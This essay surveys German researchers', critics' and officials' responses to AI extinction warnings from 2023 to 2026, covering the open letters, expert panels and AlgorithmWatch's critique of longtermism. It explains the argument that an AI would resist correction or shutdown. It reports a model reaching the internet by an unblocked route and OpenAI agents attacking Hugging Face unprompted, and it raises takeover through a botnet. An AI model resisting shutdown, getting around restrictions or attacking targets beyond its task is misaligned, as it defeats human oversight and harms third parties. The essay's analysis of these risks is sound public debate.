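# How German AI researchers and policymakers received warnings of human extinction from AI

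## The warnings and the German institutions that had to answer them

Since March 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of the largest AI companies have publicly warned that advanced AI could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. Most of them work in the United States, Canada or Britain. None of the few companies that build the most capable models is German. But Germany has a large, mostly public AI research system and a decades-old tradition of computer scientists criticising their own field, and its government was helping to write the EU's AI law when the warnings began. Researchers, critics within computer science and government officials all had to respond. Some German experts dismissed the warnings and called talk of superintelligence a sales pitch, while others signed them, though a common account holds that most were dismissive.

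### The argument and its vocabulary

According to the argument, a capable enough system that picks its actions by how well they serve a goal will try to avoid being corrected or shut down, because either would keep it from achieving that goal. Nobody knows how to guarantee that training gives a system the goal its developers intended, so they may discover a wrong goal only when the system can already stop them from fixing it.

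None of this requires malice or consciousness. "Goal" here means whatever outcome the system's behaviour reliably steers toward. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, sees four ways an AI system could come to pursue a harmful goal, according to *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), an article from the German foreign broadcaster DW. A person could instruct it to do harm, which is really misuse and the only one of the four that requires malice. Its makers could describe the goal badly, so that the system follows the instruction to a conclusion nobody intended. The system could arrive at subgoals that help with a legitimate task but do far too much harm. Further off, something like natural selection among AI systems could favour the ones that protect themselves.

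Few people dispute the claim about training, even among opponents of the warnings. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) rejected a pause in AI training in April 2023, but conceded in the same reply that probably nobody knows how to make extremely powerful systems always "reliable, helpful, honest and harmless". The disagreement is mostly about whether any system will become "capable enough", and how soon.

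An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and severe damage to humanity's prospects. The second part covers cases where people survive but lose any say over their future. Reinhard Heil, a researcher in Karlsruhe, published an interview with the science-fiction author Karl von Wendt about uncontrollable AI, and its introduction includes both parts of this definition. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It need not end in extinction, though the warnings tend not to distinguish between the two.

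*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, and a *superintelligence* is one that would far exceed them. In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a German expert network with funding from the research ministry, found that companies describing AGI stress performance and breadth of use, mostly for marketing, while the public imagines a machine that thinks and feels like a person.

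*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals and follow the rules its makers intend. Jonas Geiping, who leads a safety research group in Tübingen, gave journalists an example in August 2026 (Science Media Center Germany, *Große Sprachmodelle*, 2026). Someone tells a model to solve a task but to stay off the internet. An aligned model follows the instruction as the person meant it, while a badly aligned one gets online by a route that nobody has technically blocked. At an earlier briefing, Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz* (2023), Marcus Liwicki of Luleå University of Technology in Sweden described the usual alignment method of the time. People at the company read the model's answers and marked what it should have said or left unsaid, and the company trained the model on those judgments. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also hoped to automate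 alignment research. Liwicki pointed out that a system could drift away from human values once people were no longer part of that process, though he thought this was still closer to utopia than to practice.

Alignment is a political question as well as a technical one. At the same briefing, the ethicist Jessica Heesen and the computer scientist Holger Hoos both asked whose values a company was aligning its models with. Geiping made much the same point three years later, saying that there is no single alignment because the world has many value systems.

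### Five warnings

The first appeal came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit whose founders, according to Fortune (2023), include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023 and was in the news a week later. The signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write common safety rules requiring systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm. Losing "control of our civilization"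 was one of several worries in the letter, along with propaganda and the automation of jobs.

*Extinction warnings* in the strict sense are public statements that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The best known is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. They asked for nothing more specific. The organisers kept the statement short to make the worst risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously.

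Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him, headed the list of signatories, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Angela Kane, a German diplomat and former UN disarmament chief, also signed. The Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leader of Meta had signed. In that release the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also spoke of nearer dangers such as misinformation and malicious use, but the one-sentence statement mentions none of them. DW remarked on the day of its release that it also left open what the risks were, how severe they were and who should do something about them. These omissions made the statement easy to sign but rather hard to answer. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the German president of the European Commission, quoted it to the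 European Parliament.

The next large appeal came more than two years later, on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, a lower bar than "far exceeds". Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time beside the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and the institute later counted 134,015 signatures. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard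 AI textbook, denied that this was a ban in the usual sense and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures from an industry whose own developers see a significant chance of extinction. In its coverage, the German technology site The Decoder drily recalled that the 2023 letter had made headlines but had not slowed the industry at all.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that capabilities might soon outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. According to the text reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support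 joint work between countries on the techniques and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

The signatories did not all agree about slowing research down, either. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. Sawyer signed because having a plan seemed better than panicking in a crisis.

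Six weeks later, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the slowdown itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons: AI had begun to do a growing share of the work of building the next AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had told them to attack, among them Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps: employee-like access for outside evaluators at every frontier company, which Anthropic promised to grant at once; common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries; and an attempt to reach agreement with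 authoritarian governments too.

*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei, while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya saw a plan to concentrate power in Anthropic's hands. In November Amodei added proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. German public radio had already covered the matter on 14 September, when Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026) asked whether the end of humanity was near and reported that other experts thought such scenarios exaggerated.

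A German professor who rejected the pause letter in 2023 did not necessarily dismiss the risk of extinction. Amodei signed the extinction statement, yet he writes in the September essay that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. TUM also argued in 2023 that a pause would not help, but its reasons were that nobody could enforce one worldwide and that six months was too short to put the rules in place. Counting such rejections as dismissals of the risk would inflate the number of sceptics.

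### Who was placed to answer

With one partial exception, none of the German bodies involved was responsible for judging whether AI could end humanity, and they responded to the warnings according to their existing responsibilities.

The best-known research institution is DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit partnership of public bodies and companies that develops AI for practical use. Andreas Dengel, who heads its Kaiserslautern site, has written on DFKI's website about the singularity, the imagined point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, and regards it as a long-term possibility. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in Tübingen and Stuttgart, does basic research. The neighbouring ELLIS Institute Tübingen is part of a European network that tries to keep top machine-learning researchers on the continent. Geiping's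 group belongs to both institutes. University professors, such as Hoos in Aachen and Kristian Kersting at TU Darmstadt, speak only for themselves and so can be more frank.

The Gesellschaft für Informatik (German Informatics Society) is the professional association of the country's computer scientists. FIfF, the Forum of Computer Professionals for Peace and Social Responsibility, grew out of the peace movement of the 1980s and works on computing in war and surveillance. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit with an office in Berlin, investigates how automated decisions affect people's rights. FIfF and AlgorithmWatch are both close to *critical informatics*, the German tradition of computer scientists and allied scholars who study computing as a matter of power, work and rights. People who had spent years documenting harms from existing systems had an obvious reason to ask which problems a debate about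 extinction would distract from.

The partial exception is ITAS, the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis, which belongs to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). ITAS is Germany's main center for *technology assessment*, publicly funded research that weighs a technology's consequences on behalf of parliaments and ministries. Its researchers took up the question directly in the project they present in *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*.

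Several federal ministries shared AI policy in 2023. The economics and justice ministries led on the EU's AI law, the transport ministry also handled digital affairs, and the research ministry funded much of the science. Since May 2025 Germany has had a separate ministry for digital affairs and the modernisation of the state. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity authority, warns of security holes, sets technical standards and advises the rest of the state. Loss of control falls within its remit mainly when a misbehaving AI system looks like an attacker, as happened at Hugging Face.

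### The Science Media Center's panels

Much of what can be known about expert opinion in Germany comes through the Science Media Center Germany, a non-profit in Cologne that collects statements from researchers and passes them to journalists. According to *Wissenschaftskommunikation* (2024), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), the center's staff follow public debate and approach researchers when they see a need. They choose from more than 1,000 contacts, based on proven expertise in the subject and scientific standing. The Klaus Tschira Foundation is by far the largest donor. Companies, universities, research organisations and media houses also give, within limits that protect the editors' independence.

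The research service gives an example from December 2022, when an American laboratory announced that a fusion experiment had yielded more energy than went in. The Center published comments from researchers at three German institutions the same day. The researchers called the result a great scientific success, but pointed out that the calculation counted only the fuel and left out the rest of the apparatus. The Center is good at the quick expert assessment that journalists want from it, as this example shows. The format may also favour sobering answers over alarmed ones, though nobody has shown this for AI. The research service mentions that scholars have studied whether the Center steers which topics and sources science desks choose.

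Three of Science Media Center Germany's panels are directly relevant to the warnings. On 1 December 2023, Heesen, Hoos, Kersting and Liwicki discussed whether AI was on the way to superintelligence. The moderator, Bastian Zimmermann, recalled that when the open letters appeared, people had often objected that "diffuse" worries about the future obscured real problems such as bias and the market power of a few firms. Zimmermann thought public debate had since matured enough to discuss AGI without that objection. In August 2025, Hoos returned for the briefing recorded in *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), with Thilo Hagendorff, who studies the ethics of generative AI in Stuttgart, and the Tübingen linguist Michael Franke. On 25 August 2026, Kersting returned with Geiping and Anne Lauscher, professor of trustworthy AI in Hamburg. The moderator opened that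 panel by talking about models that get around safety measures and obtain internet access unnoticed.

The three panels had ten seats, filled by eight people, all of them academics and one based in Sweden. They included no civil servants, company engineers or campaigners, and nobody selected the panelists by sampling. The 2026 transcript is an unedited machine transcription, and the Center accepts no responsibility for its accuracy, so single words in it are weak evidence. Kersting and Hoos each appeared twice, which lets us compare their answers at different dates. If either says something new the second time, that expert has changed position or at least emphasis. A difference in tone between whole panels may only mean that different people accepted the invitation.

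## The case that extinction warnings are hype and a distraction

In June 2023, within weeks of the Center for AI Safety's statement, a commentary on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org called AI hype "the best marketing that tech companies could wish for." Fersen (2026), in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung*, thinks this sentence still sums up the German debate. Fersen regrets this because, in Fersen's impression, much of the public now takes any talk of superintelligence for Silicon Valley advertising. That impression is not based on a survey, but many German critics have argued that AI hype serves as marketing, and some have argued it well.

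Critics who call extinction warnings hype usually make several claims at once. They say the warnings advertise the product and draw attention away from biased decisions, badly paid data work, surveillance and the market power of a few firms. They also say the warnings make political questions look like engineering problems and come from a wealthy movement with its own ethics. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while the rest are false. Even if all of them were true, the risk could still be large, since people can use a real danger to advertise.

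### Selling the monster

Critics argue that a company can promote its product by warning that it might kill everyone, odd as that seems. They reason that only an immensely powerful machine could be so dangerous, so investors who hear the warning will conclude that the company is close to building one.

*Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, an essay in UMBAU, from the art and design university in Karlsruhe, extends the charge to scientists outside the companies. It criticizes the signatories of an open letter, who included researchers at Cambridge and Harvard, for "criti-hype". The term means criticism that accepts the seller's account of what a product can do but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. The essayist is worried instead about companies that put software into everyday products before it can do what they promise. Critics of this kind think AI is dangerous because it is worse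 than advertised.

At a Science Media Center Germany panel in December 2023, Jessica Heesen, who works on media ethics and the philosophy of technology in Tübingen, said that people at OpenAI imagine a malicious superintelligence and then conveniently supply the tools against it under the name of alignment. She called this a great marketing gimmick and said she had never understood why the superintelligence should be malicious. In her view, using the word "alignment" also let the company control the discussion. Computer scientists already had an established research field for fairness, accountability and transparency, and "ethics by design", the rule that developers must look for unexpected side effects from the start, was older still. Heesen had the impression that OpenAI had not connected its project with any of this work and had defined the problem for itself.

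Heesen also discussed a standard scenario in which someone asks an AI system for a remedy against lung cancer and it starts killing people, because without people there is no lung cancer. She called this completely unrealistic science fiction. Yet later in the same briefing she said that AI systems already have a certain autonomy, can get out of control through feedback loops and need limits. She treated this as a matter of product safety, like the safety of a surgical robot. So she accepted a modest form of loss of control but rejected the idea of a monstrous AI. Her disagreement with the more careful signatories is therefore smaller than it first sounds, because their argument doesn't depend on a monstrous AI either, only on a badly specified goal.

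### What the warnings crowd out

Heesen also objected that the alignment debate is technocratic. Its participants propose to solve an ethical problem by improving machine learning, which she thought worthwhile but far from enough. An ethicist would ask who benefits from an application and whom it harms. Holger Hoos put the question as "whose values?" and credited Heesen with the thought. She made the point more bluntly, saying that earning a lot of money is a human value too and that right-wing populists also have human values. People have to negotiate values before anyone can align a machine with them.

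Rehak (2023), in *Zwischen Macht und Mythos*, gives two examples of how a technical choice can hide a political one. A lending system that judges people by income cannot be both accurate and fair, because accurate predictions reproduce the pay gap between men and women, and correcting for the gap makes the predictions mathematically wrong. The second example is software that police forces have bought to predict where crime will happen. Rehak writes that it would mostly have pointed to business districts and financial centres if its makers had weighted past crimes by the money lost. Improving the software could not settle which weighting to choose.

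Alignment research would be useful even if a parliament settled all its disagreements about values, because parliament would still need a method for making an AI system follow the result. Critics and alignment researchers are working on different parts of the problem, and the critics' complaint is about which part gets the money and prestige.

Even before ChatGPT, *Terminator wird uns nicht retten* (2018), a post on the blog of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, contained the argument that science fiction distracts from the ethical and legal problems AI already poses. *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023) is an interview with the governance expert Urs Gasser, published by the Technical University of Munich (TUM) in April 2023. In its introduction, the university wrote that the interview would cover important questions from which the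 open letter calling for a pause in AI training "deflects attention". The Bamberg researcher Andreas Jungherr told ZVKI, a German centre for trustworthy AI, that stories of superintelligence have a long tradition but no real place in the debate.

Rehak argues that people should be debating issues other than extinction, including exploitative supply chains for data work (especially in the global South), personalised surveillance, AI-generated spam and fraud, dependence on a few companies, military uses, energy consumption, and the use of AI in welfare, lending, hiring and criminal trials. Rehak expects AI neither to exterminate humanity nor to save it, and attributes the continued talk of extinction to business motives and films.

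At the 2023 panel, Kristian Kersting complained that because of the open letters, people now discussed a possible AGI as if it mattered as much as climate change. He feared that some did so to distract, and used the word *Nebelkerzen* (smoke grenades). Hoos, who had compared AGI to an asteroid impact, agreed that nobody should use asteroids as an excuse to neglect the climate, and named election manipulation with existing AI as a more urgent worry. But he was glad that some people at NASA think about asteroids, and thought some AI researchers should likewise think about AGI, as long as the subject did not dominate public debate.

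Hoos's answer makes the disagreement about how many people should work on the risk, since almost everyone wants some people, but not all, to do so. Neglecting other subjects would be easier to justify if the asteroid were actually on its way, so how much attention is too much depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is. The distraction argument cannot settle that likelihood by itself.

### AlgorithmWatch against longtermism

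The most systematic German version of the critique is *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). It criticizes two schools of thought behind many of the warnings. *Effective altruism* is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. *Longtermism* is the related view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions, though the paper defines it more strongly, as the view that such effects should "dominate".

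AlgorithmWatch begins its critique by saying that it takes long-term risks seriously and objects to AGI as the sole focus, a concession that summaries tend to omit. It also accepts that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world, but it rejects the reasoning that longtermists build on this.

Loi and colleagues' first charge is technological determinism. They argue that people start by assuming superintelligence might arrive and end up treating its arrival as given. The only question left is then how to align it, when citizens could have asked which AI systems they want, who should build them and under what conditions. Loi and colleagues quote Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI is "now confident we know how to build AGI". They also quote the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who argue that things can only go on as usual if current AI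 trends effectively stop.

Loi and colleagues' charge of determinism is fair against Altman but fits many of the others less well. MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolate a trend, perhaps badly, but they also describe what would have to happen for it to stop, so they aren't claiming it is inevitable. A footnote even cites, as an example of pessimistic determinism, an article by the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that calls for shutting AI development down, which makes sense only if he believes it can be stopped. The people who signed the pause letter, or the call to prohibit superintelligence a month after this paper, were asking for the political choice that Loi and colleagues want to keep open.

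The second charge is false precision, and here the arithmetic matters. An *expected value* is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI ends humanity, and that otherwise 10 quadrillion people (10^16) will live in the future. The second number is invented for illustration; longtermists have used larger and smaller ones. The expected loss is then

0.01 × 10^16 = 10^14 lives,

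or about 12,500 times the number of people now alive. Now imagine a research grant that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. That is a reduction of one in a million, so the grant is worth

0.000001 × 10^16 = 10^10 lives.

Ten billion expected lives is ten times as many as a programme certain to save a billion people today would save. By this reckoning the grant is the better choice, and so is almost anything else that slightly lowers the probability of extinction. Doubting the 1% changes little. If the risk is a hundred times smaller and the grant removes the same fraction of it, the grant still saves an expected 100 million lives, and assuming a hundred times more future people brings the figure back to ten billion. Loi and colleagues make this point when they write that once existential risk is considered, it outweighs concerns about the present, however speculative its probability.

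Loi and colleagues reject multiplying a 1% probability of extinction by an enormous number, partly because this makes the 1% look like a measurement. Anyone can check the probability of heads by tossing a coin many times, but the 1% is a personal judgment, or at best an average of experts' judgments, about something that has never happened. There may also be a bias in which dangers people calculate at all. A machine that pursues the wrong goal is a short causal story and easy to model. Loi and colleagues describe a longer one, in which human rights violations erode democracy, eroded democracies fail to coordinate, and states that cannot coordinate cannot deal with existential threats. They think this story is comparably plausible and much less studied, though they admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

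The objection to subjective probabilities is weaker than it looks. Decision theorists have applied expected utility to personal degrees of belief since the 1950s, and governments plan for many events that have no track record. Declining to name a number doesn't avoid the problem, because a ministry that spends nothing on a risk is acting as if the probability were very low. But Loi and colleagues are right that a guess should not be given the same weight as a measurement, and the example above depends almost entirely on a guess.

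It is worth running the sum again without the future people. One percent of the 8 billion now alive is 80 million expected deaths, close to the population of Germany. That would be a very serious risk on almost any ethical view, with no longtermism required. The research grant, however, is now worth

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 lives,

which is a good result, but a vaccination programme could beat it. So it is the future population that makes extinction override everything else. Without it, extinction becomes one large problem among several, to be compared with the others in the ordinary way. The Center for AI Safety's statement asks for no more than this. Its signatories called extinction from AI "a" global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and one can sign that without being a longtermist. The paper's objection to the multiplication is strong against people who actually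 rank causes by it. Against the rest of the signatories it leaves the plain question of whether 1% is anywhere near right.

### Neutrality and money

Loi and colleagues argue that making human extinction the priority only looks neutral because almost everyone is against extinction. Numbers of lives fit into a calculation of consequences more easily than dignity or justice, so in their view anyone who sets priorities this way has already sided with utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one with the best total consequences. People who start from rights hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights. Because of this conflict, Loi and colleagues think that people working on near-term and long-term risks cannot cooperate at present. The two kinds of work could inform each other in theory, but one framework "is designed to override the other".

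That last step holds only for strict longtermists. An engineer and a civil-rights lawyer who both want outside testing of AI models before release can work together, whatever their views on the far future.

Loi and colleagues end their paper by arguing that a focus on superintelligence suits AI companies because it costs them nothing in the near term. If AI stays controllable, their profits are safe, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about profits. Meanwhile, the companies can cite their safety research as proof of responsibility, and nearer problems, such as chatbots that manipulate users emotionally, may be underfunded. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder close to effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They also link the funder to the US Senate, where one of its fellowships placed Max Katz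 with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024.

The Heinrich case shows access, but not what Katz or Open Philanthropy changed. $336 million is a lot of money, but whether it is "outsized" depends on what funders spend on present harms, a figure Loi and colleagues don't give. The argument about profits fits the one-sentence statement of May 2023 well, since the statement committed its signatories to nothing, but it fits the pause letter badly. The letter's signatories wanted a halt to the most advanced training, new regulators and liability for harm, all of which would have cost AI companies money immediately.

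AlgorithmWatch presents its existing work as an alternative. Its staff develop methods for assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights, have studied how well chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation worked in German regional elections, and report on data centres and data workers. They are willing to borrow forecasting methods, provided that a focus on numbers doesn't lead people to overlook rights. They hope to leave behind institutions "capable of facing whatever future arrives", an aim longtermists could share, though they might disagree about which institutions are needed.

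### The tobacco comparison

Seven months later AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism made the case more aggressively. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, starts at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where the heads of several cigarette companies agreed to ask for more evidence that smoking was harmful rather than fight the existing evidence directly. Other industries copied them, and Meta and YouTube still use the method in court. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have invented the opposite method. Instead of casting doubt on present harms, they draw attention away from them by claiming that their own products might wipe out civilisation, a tactic even the nuclear industry never tried.

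Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Official papers on AI risk, such as one from the US government in 2016 and one from the European Commission in 2021, did not list the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the EU's AI Act was being negotiated, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium, which none of the executives then observed. In September Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules of American AI companies. Kayser-Bril writes that a few months after that she pushed to weaken much of the act. As a precedent, Kayser-Bril cites Musk's promotion in 2013 of the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, and says his aim was to stop a high-speed railway in California.

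Kayser-Bril's article wrongly says that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the May 2023 statement. They signed it, but a non-profit published it, and the first two names on it were Hinton and Bengio. The mistake matters to the argument because it makes the statement look like an industry manoeuvre, when it looks more like something that scientists and campaigners started and executives joined, whether for good or bad reasons.

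Kayser-Bril also has no evidence of a meeting or an agreement like those that historians of tobacco can point to, and acknowledges this. He writes that perhaps there was a secret meeting in the spring of 2023, but more likely the executives saw how well the story worked and pushed ahead. That is quite possible. But executives who were sincerely worried and competing too hard to stop would probably have acted the same way, so we can't tell from the sequence of events alone which explanation is right.

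### The killing machine

At the end of February 2026 the news magazine *Der Spiegel* put "Deadly Intelligence" on its cover, with a robot's head, half human and half metal skull, and compared AI with the atomic bomb. On 18 March the Humboldt Institute (HIIG) blog published a reply, *Forget the "killing machine"* (2026), by Matthias Kettemann, a legal scholar, and Frederik Efferenn, the institute's head of science communication. It carries a note that such posts do not necessarily represent the institute's view.

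Kettemann and Efferenn complain that the magazine's reporters lumped together chatbots misused by hackers, drones over Ukraine, autonomous fighter jets and Chinese robots, and then linked them all to AGI, which does not exist. The reporters quoted Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI destroys humanity and Hinton's of 10 to 20%. They object that there is no scientific way to assess such figures. AlgorithmWatch makes the same point about probabilities, and it has the same limit, because an estimate of zero can't be checked either.

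Their distraction argument is strongest on weapons, where they name what the dramatic story left out. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention since 2014, and in December 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on them. According to Kettemann and Efferenn, the reporters mentioned the vote briefly and never used the term under which states negotiate, so readers learned to fear killer robots but not where governments are deciding about them. This criticism is much easier to check than a general remark that apocalyptic talk hides "real problems".

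For contrast, they describe a bank where a statistical model estimates whether a customer will repay a loan. A loan officer then looks at what the model misses, such as a young self-employed person with a sound business and a short credit history. They write that the best automated systems can detect when they have too little data and stop. They base this on a general view of technology from the social study of science: machines "do not simply act. They are deployed."

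This is hard to dispute as a statement about responsibility, but the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents counts against it as a statement about control. People had deployed the agents, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A court could hold OpenAI responsible for every step even if nobody at the company could have foreseen it. Kettemann and Efferenn would no doubt reply that this calls for better institutions around the machine, which the people who signed the warnings also want.

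### Weizenbaum's heirs

German critics could answer so quickly because they had been debating exaggerated claims about computers for decades. Their central figure is Joseph Weizenbaum, who was born into a Jewish family in Berlin in 1923, fled with them to the United States in the 1930s and became a computer scientist at MIT. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute named after him, tells his story in its brochure *Künstliche Intelligenz zwischen Mythos und Kritik*.

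In 1964 Weizenbaum began writing ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched a user's typed answer for keywords and turned the answer into a new question, or asked the user to go on. Some users felt understood even though the program understood nothing, which is now called the ELIZA effect. This surprised Weizenbaum, and he was angry when psychotherapists began to consider using such programs on patients. He spent much of the rest of his life attacking the myth of the superhuman machine.

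His reasons were moral as well as technical. He thought that people who describe a brain as a "meat machine" will end up treating humans like machines. He recalled that the Nazis had prepared for mass murder by calling Jews vermin, and feared that machine metaphors likewise destroy reverence for human beings. The founding critic of AI myths therefore did worry about the end of humanity, but his fear was that such metaphors would make people find the possibility bearable.

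In the brochure, the institute applies this to parcel delivery. For years, companies have announced that robots and drones will soon deliver parcels. Delivery has become much faster without the robots, because the announcements alone put couriers under pressure to work like machines. The example explains how a story about future technology, in this case a promise of automation, harms people in the present. The brochure does not explain how warnings of extinction would do the same.

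Critical informatics adopted Weizenbaum's suspicion of anything that makes a computer look like a person. Rehak, who explicitly draws on this tradition, argues that calling an AI system an independent actor draws attention away from the company or authority that built or bought it for its own purposes. FIfF's journal, FIfF-Kommunikation, reprinted Rehak's essay in an early 2024 issue, directly after an article on Weizenbaum. A reader trained in this school sees two familiar mistakes in an extinction warning: it treats the machine as a person and leaves out the manufacturer.

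The training can also mislead critics. Rehak distinguishes action, which requires intention and an inner picture of the situation, from behaviour, and argues that AI systems are capable only of behaviour. But the argument about loss of control requires only behaviour, since a goal in that argument is just the outcome a system reliably steers towards. Showing that a machine has no will therefore answers only the version of the warning found in films, and Heesen's cold and malicious superintelligence belongs to that version too. Many German researchers also doubt that any system can steer that well, but that is a separate objection.

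People in critical informatics were also divided. FIfF-Kommunikation's *IT-Gestaltung für Gute Arbeit* (September 2023) carried two quite different reactions. The association's chair, Stefan Hügel, wrote that one might dismiss fears of superhuman AI as alarmist, but that it would probably be unwise to ignore the possibility. He quoted the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that we must act so that genuine human life on earth can continue, and added that we would have to apply this principle before we lose control of the development. He then turned to civil rights and data protection, where the risks were already serious enough, and called for an early-warning system that would not be left to a few large platforms.

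Karl Hans Bläsius and Jörg Siekmann, two AI researchers who have long warned of accidental nuclear war, defended the extinction statement. They thought the public should take its signatories as seriously as it should have taken climate scientists decades earlier. They noted that German critics had accused the signatories of seeking attention for their products and influence over regulation, but had hardly discussed the risks themselves. Bläsius and Siekmann listed six risks: autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear early-warning systems, AI-driven warfare in general, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and superintelligence. In nuclear early warning, they wrote, hypersonic missiles may leave only minutes or seconds for a decision. They considered superintelligence worth discussing but still too speculative compared with the rest. They warned that several of these disasters, unlike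 climate change, could arrive suddenly and leave no time to react.

Their article fits neither camp, because they endorsed the warning but mostly feared military technology that FIfF had opposed since the 1980s. If AI can help cause a nuclear war, both sides usually draw the line between present harms and extinction in the wrong place.

### "No product to sell"

The first reply to the hype argument is that many of the people who signed the warnings have nothing to sell. Fersen names Hinton, who said at the Nobel banquet in 2024 that we have no idea whether we can stay in control, and Bengio, who founded a non-profit for safer AI in 2025. Stuart Russell is a university professor. In Germany, Hoos signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, and he said in the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI* that he wanted to use the time to find out where current systems are weak and which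 rules they need. BvD's *6-monatige Pause für KI-Entwicklung* (2023) lists Thomas Spaeing, head of the association of German data protection officers, as another signatory. His profession deals with present harms, and he evidently didn't think the letter would distract from them.

This refutes the strongest version of the charge, that the warnings are only advertising. But a weaker version is still possible, because OpenAI can profit from the impression Hinton makes even if he is sincere.

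Fersen also argues that if the warnings raised share prices, the industry would be promoting them as hard as it could. Companies do promote superintelligence, as when Mark Zuckerberg promised a "personal superintelligence for everyone" in July 2025, but they fight warnings about it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz started a $100 million network to support election candidates friendly to AI. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen described many of those who warn as "paid to be doomers". In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favor.

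Sacks's attack is awkward for AlgorithmWatch, because Loi and colleagues had written only a month earlier that longtermism and effective altruism align well with political activity from the current US administration. But it is also too simple to treat "the industry" as having one position. OpenAI is on both sides, since Altman signed the extinction statement while the company's president pays to elect politicians who want light rules. Fersen also stresses that German critics now unintentionally talk like Andreessen and Sacks. Fersen is right about the resemblance, which should perhaps make the critics uncomfortable, but it isn't evidence against their argument.

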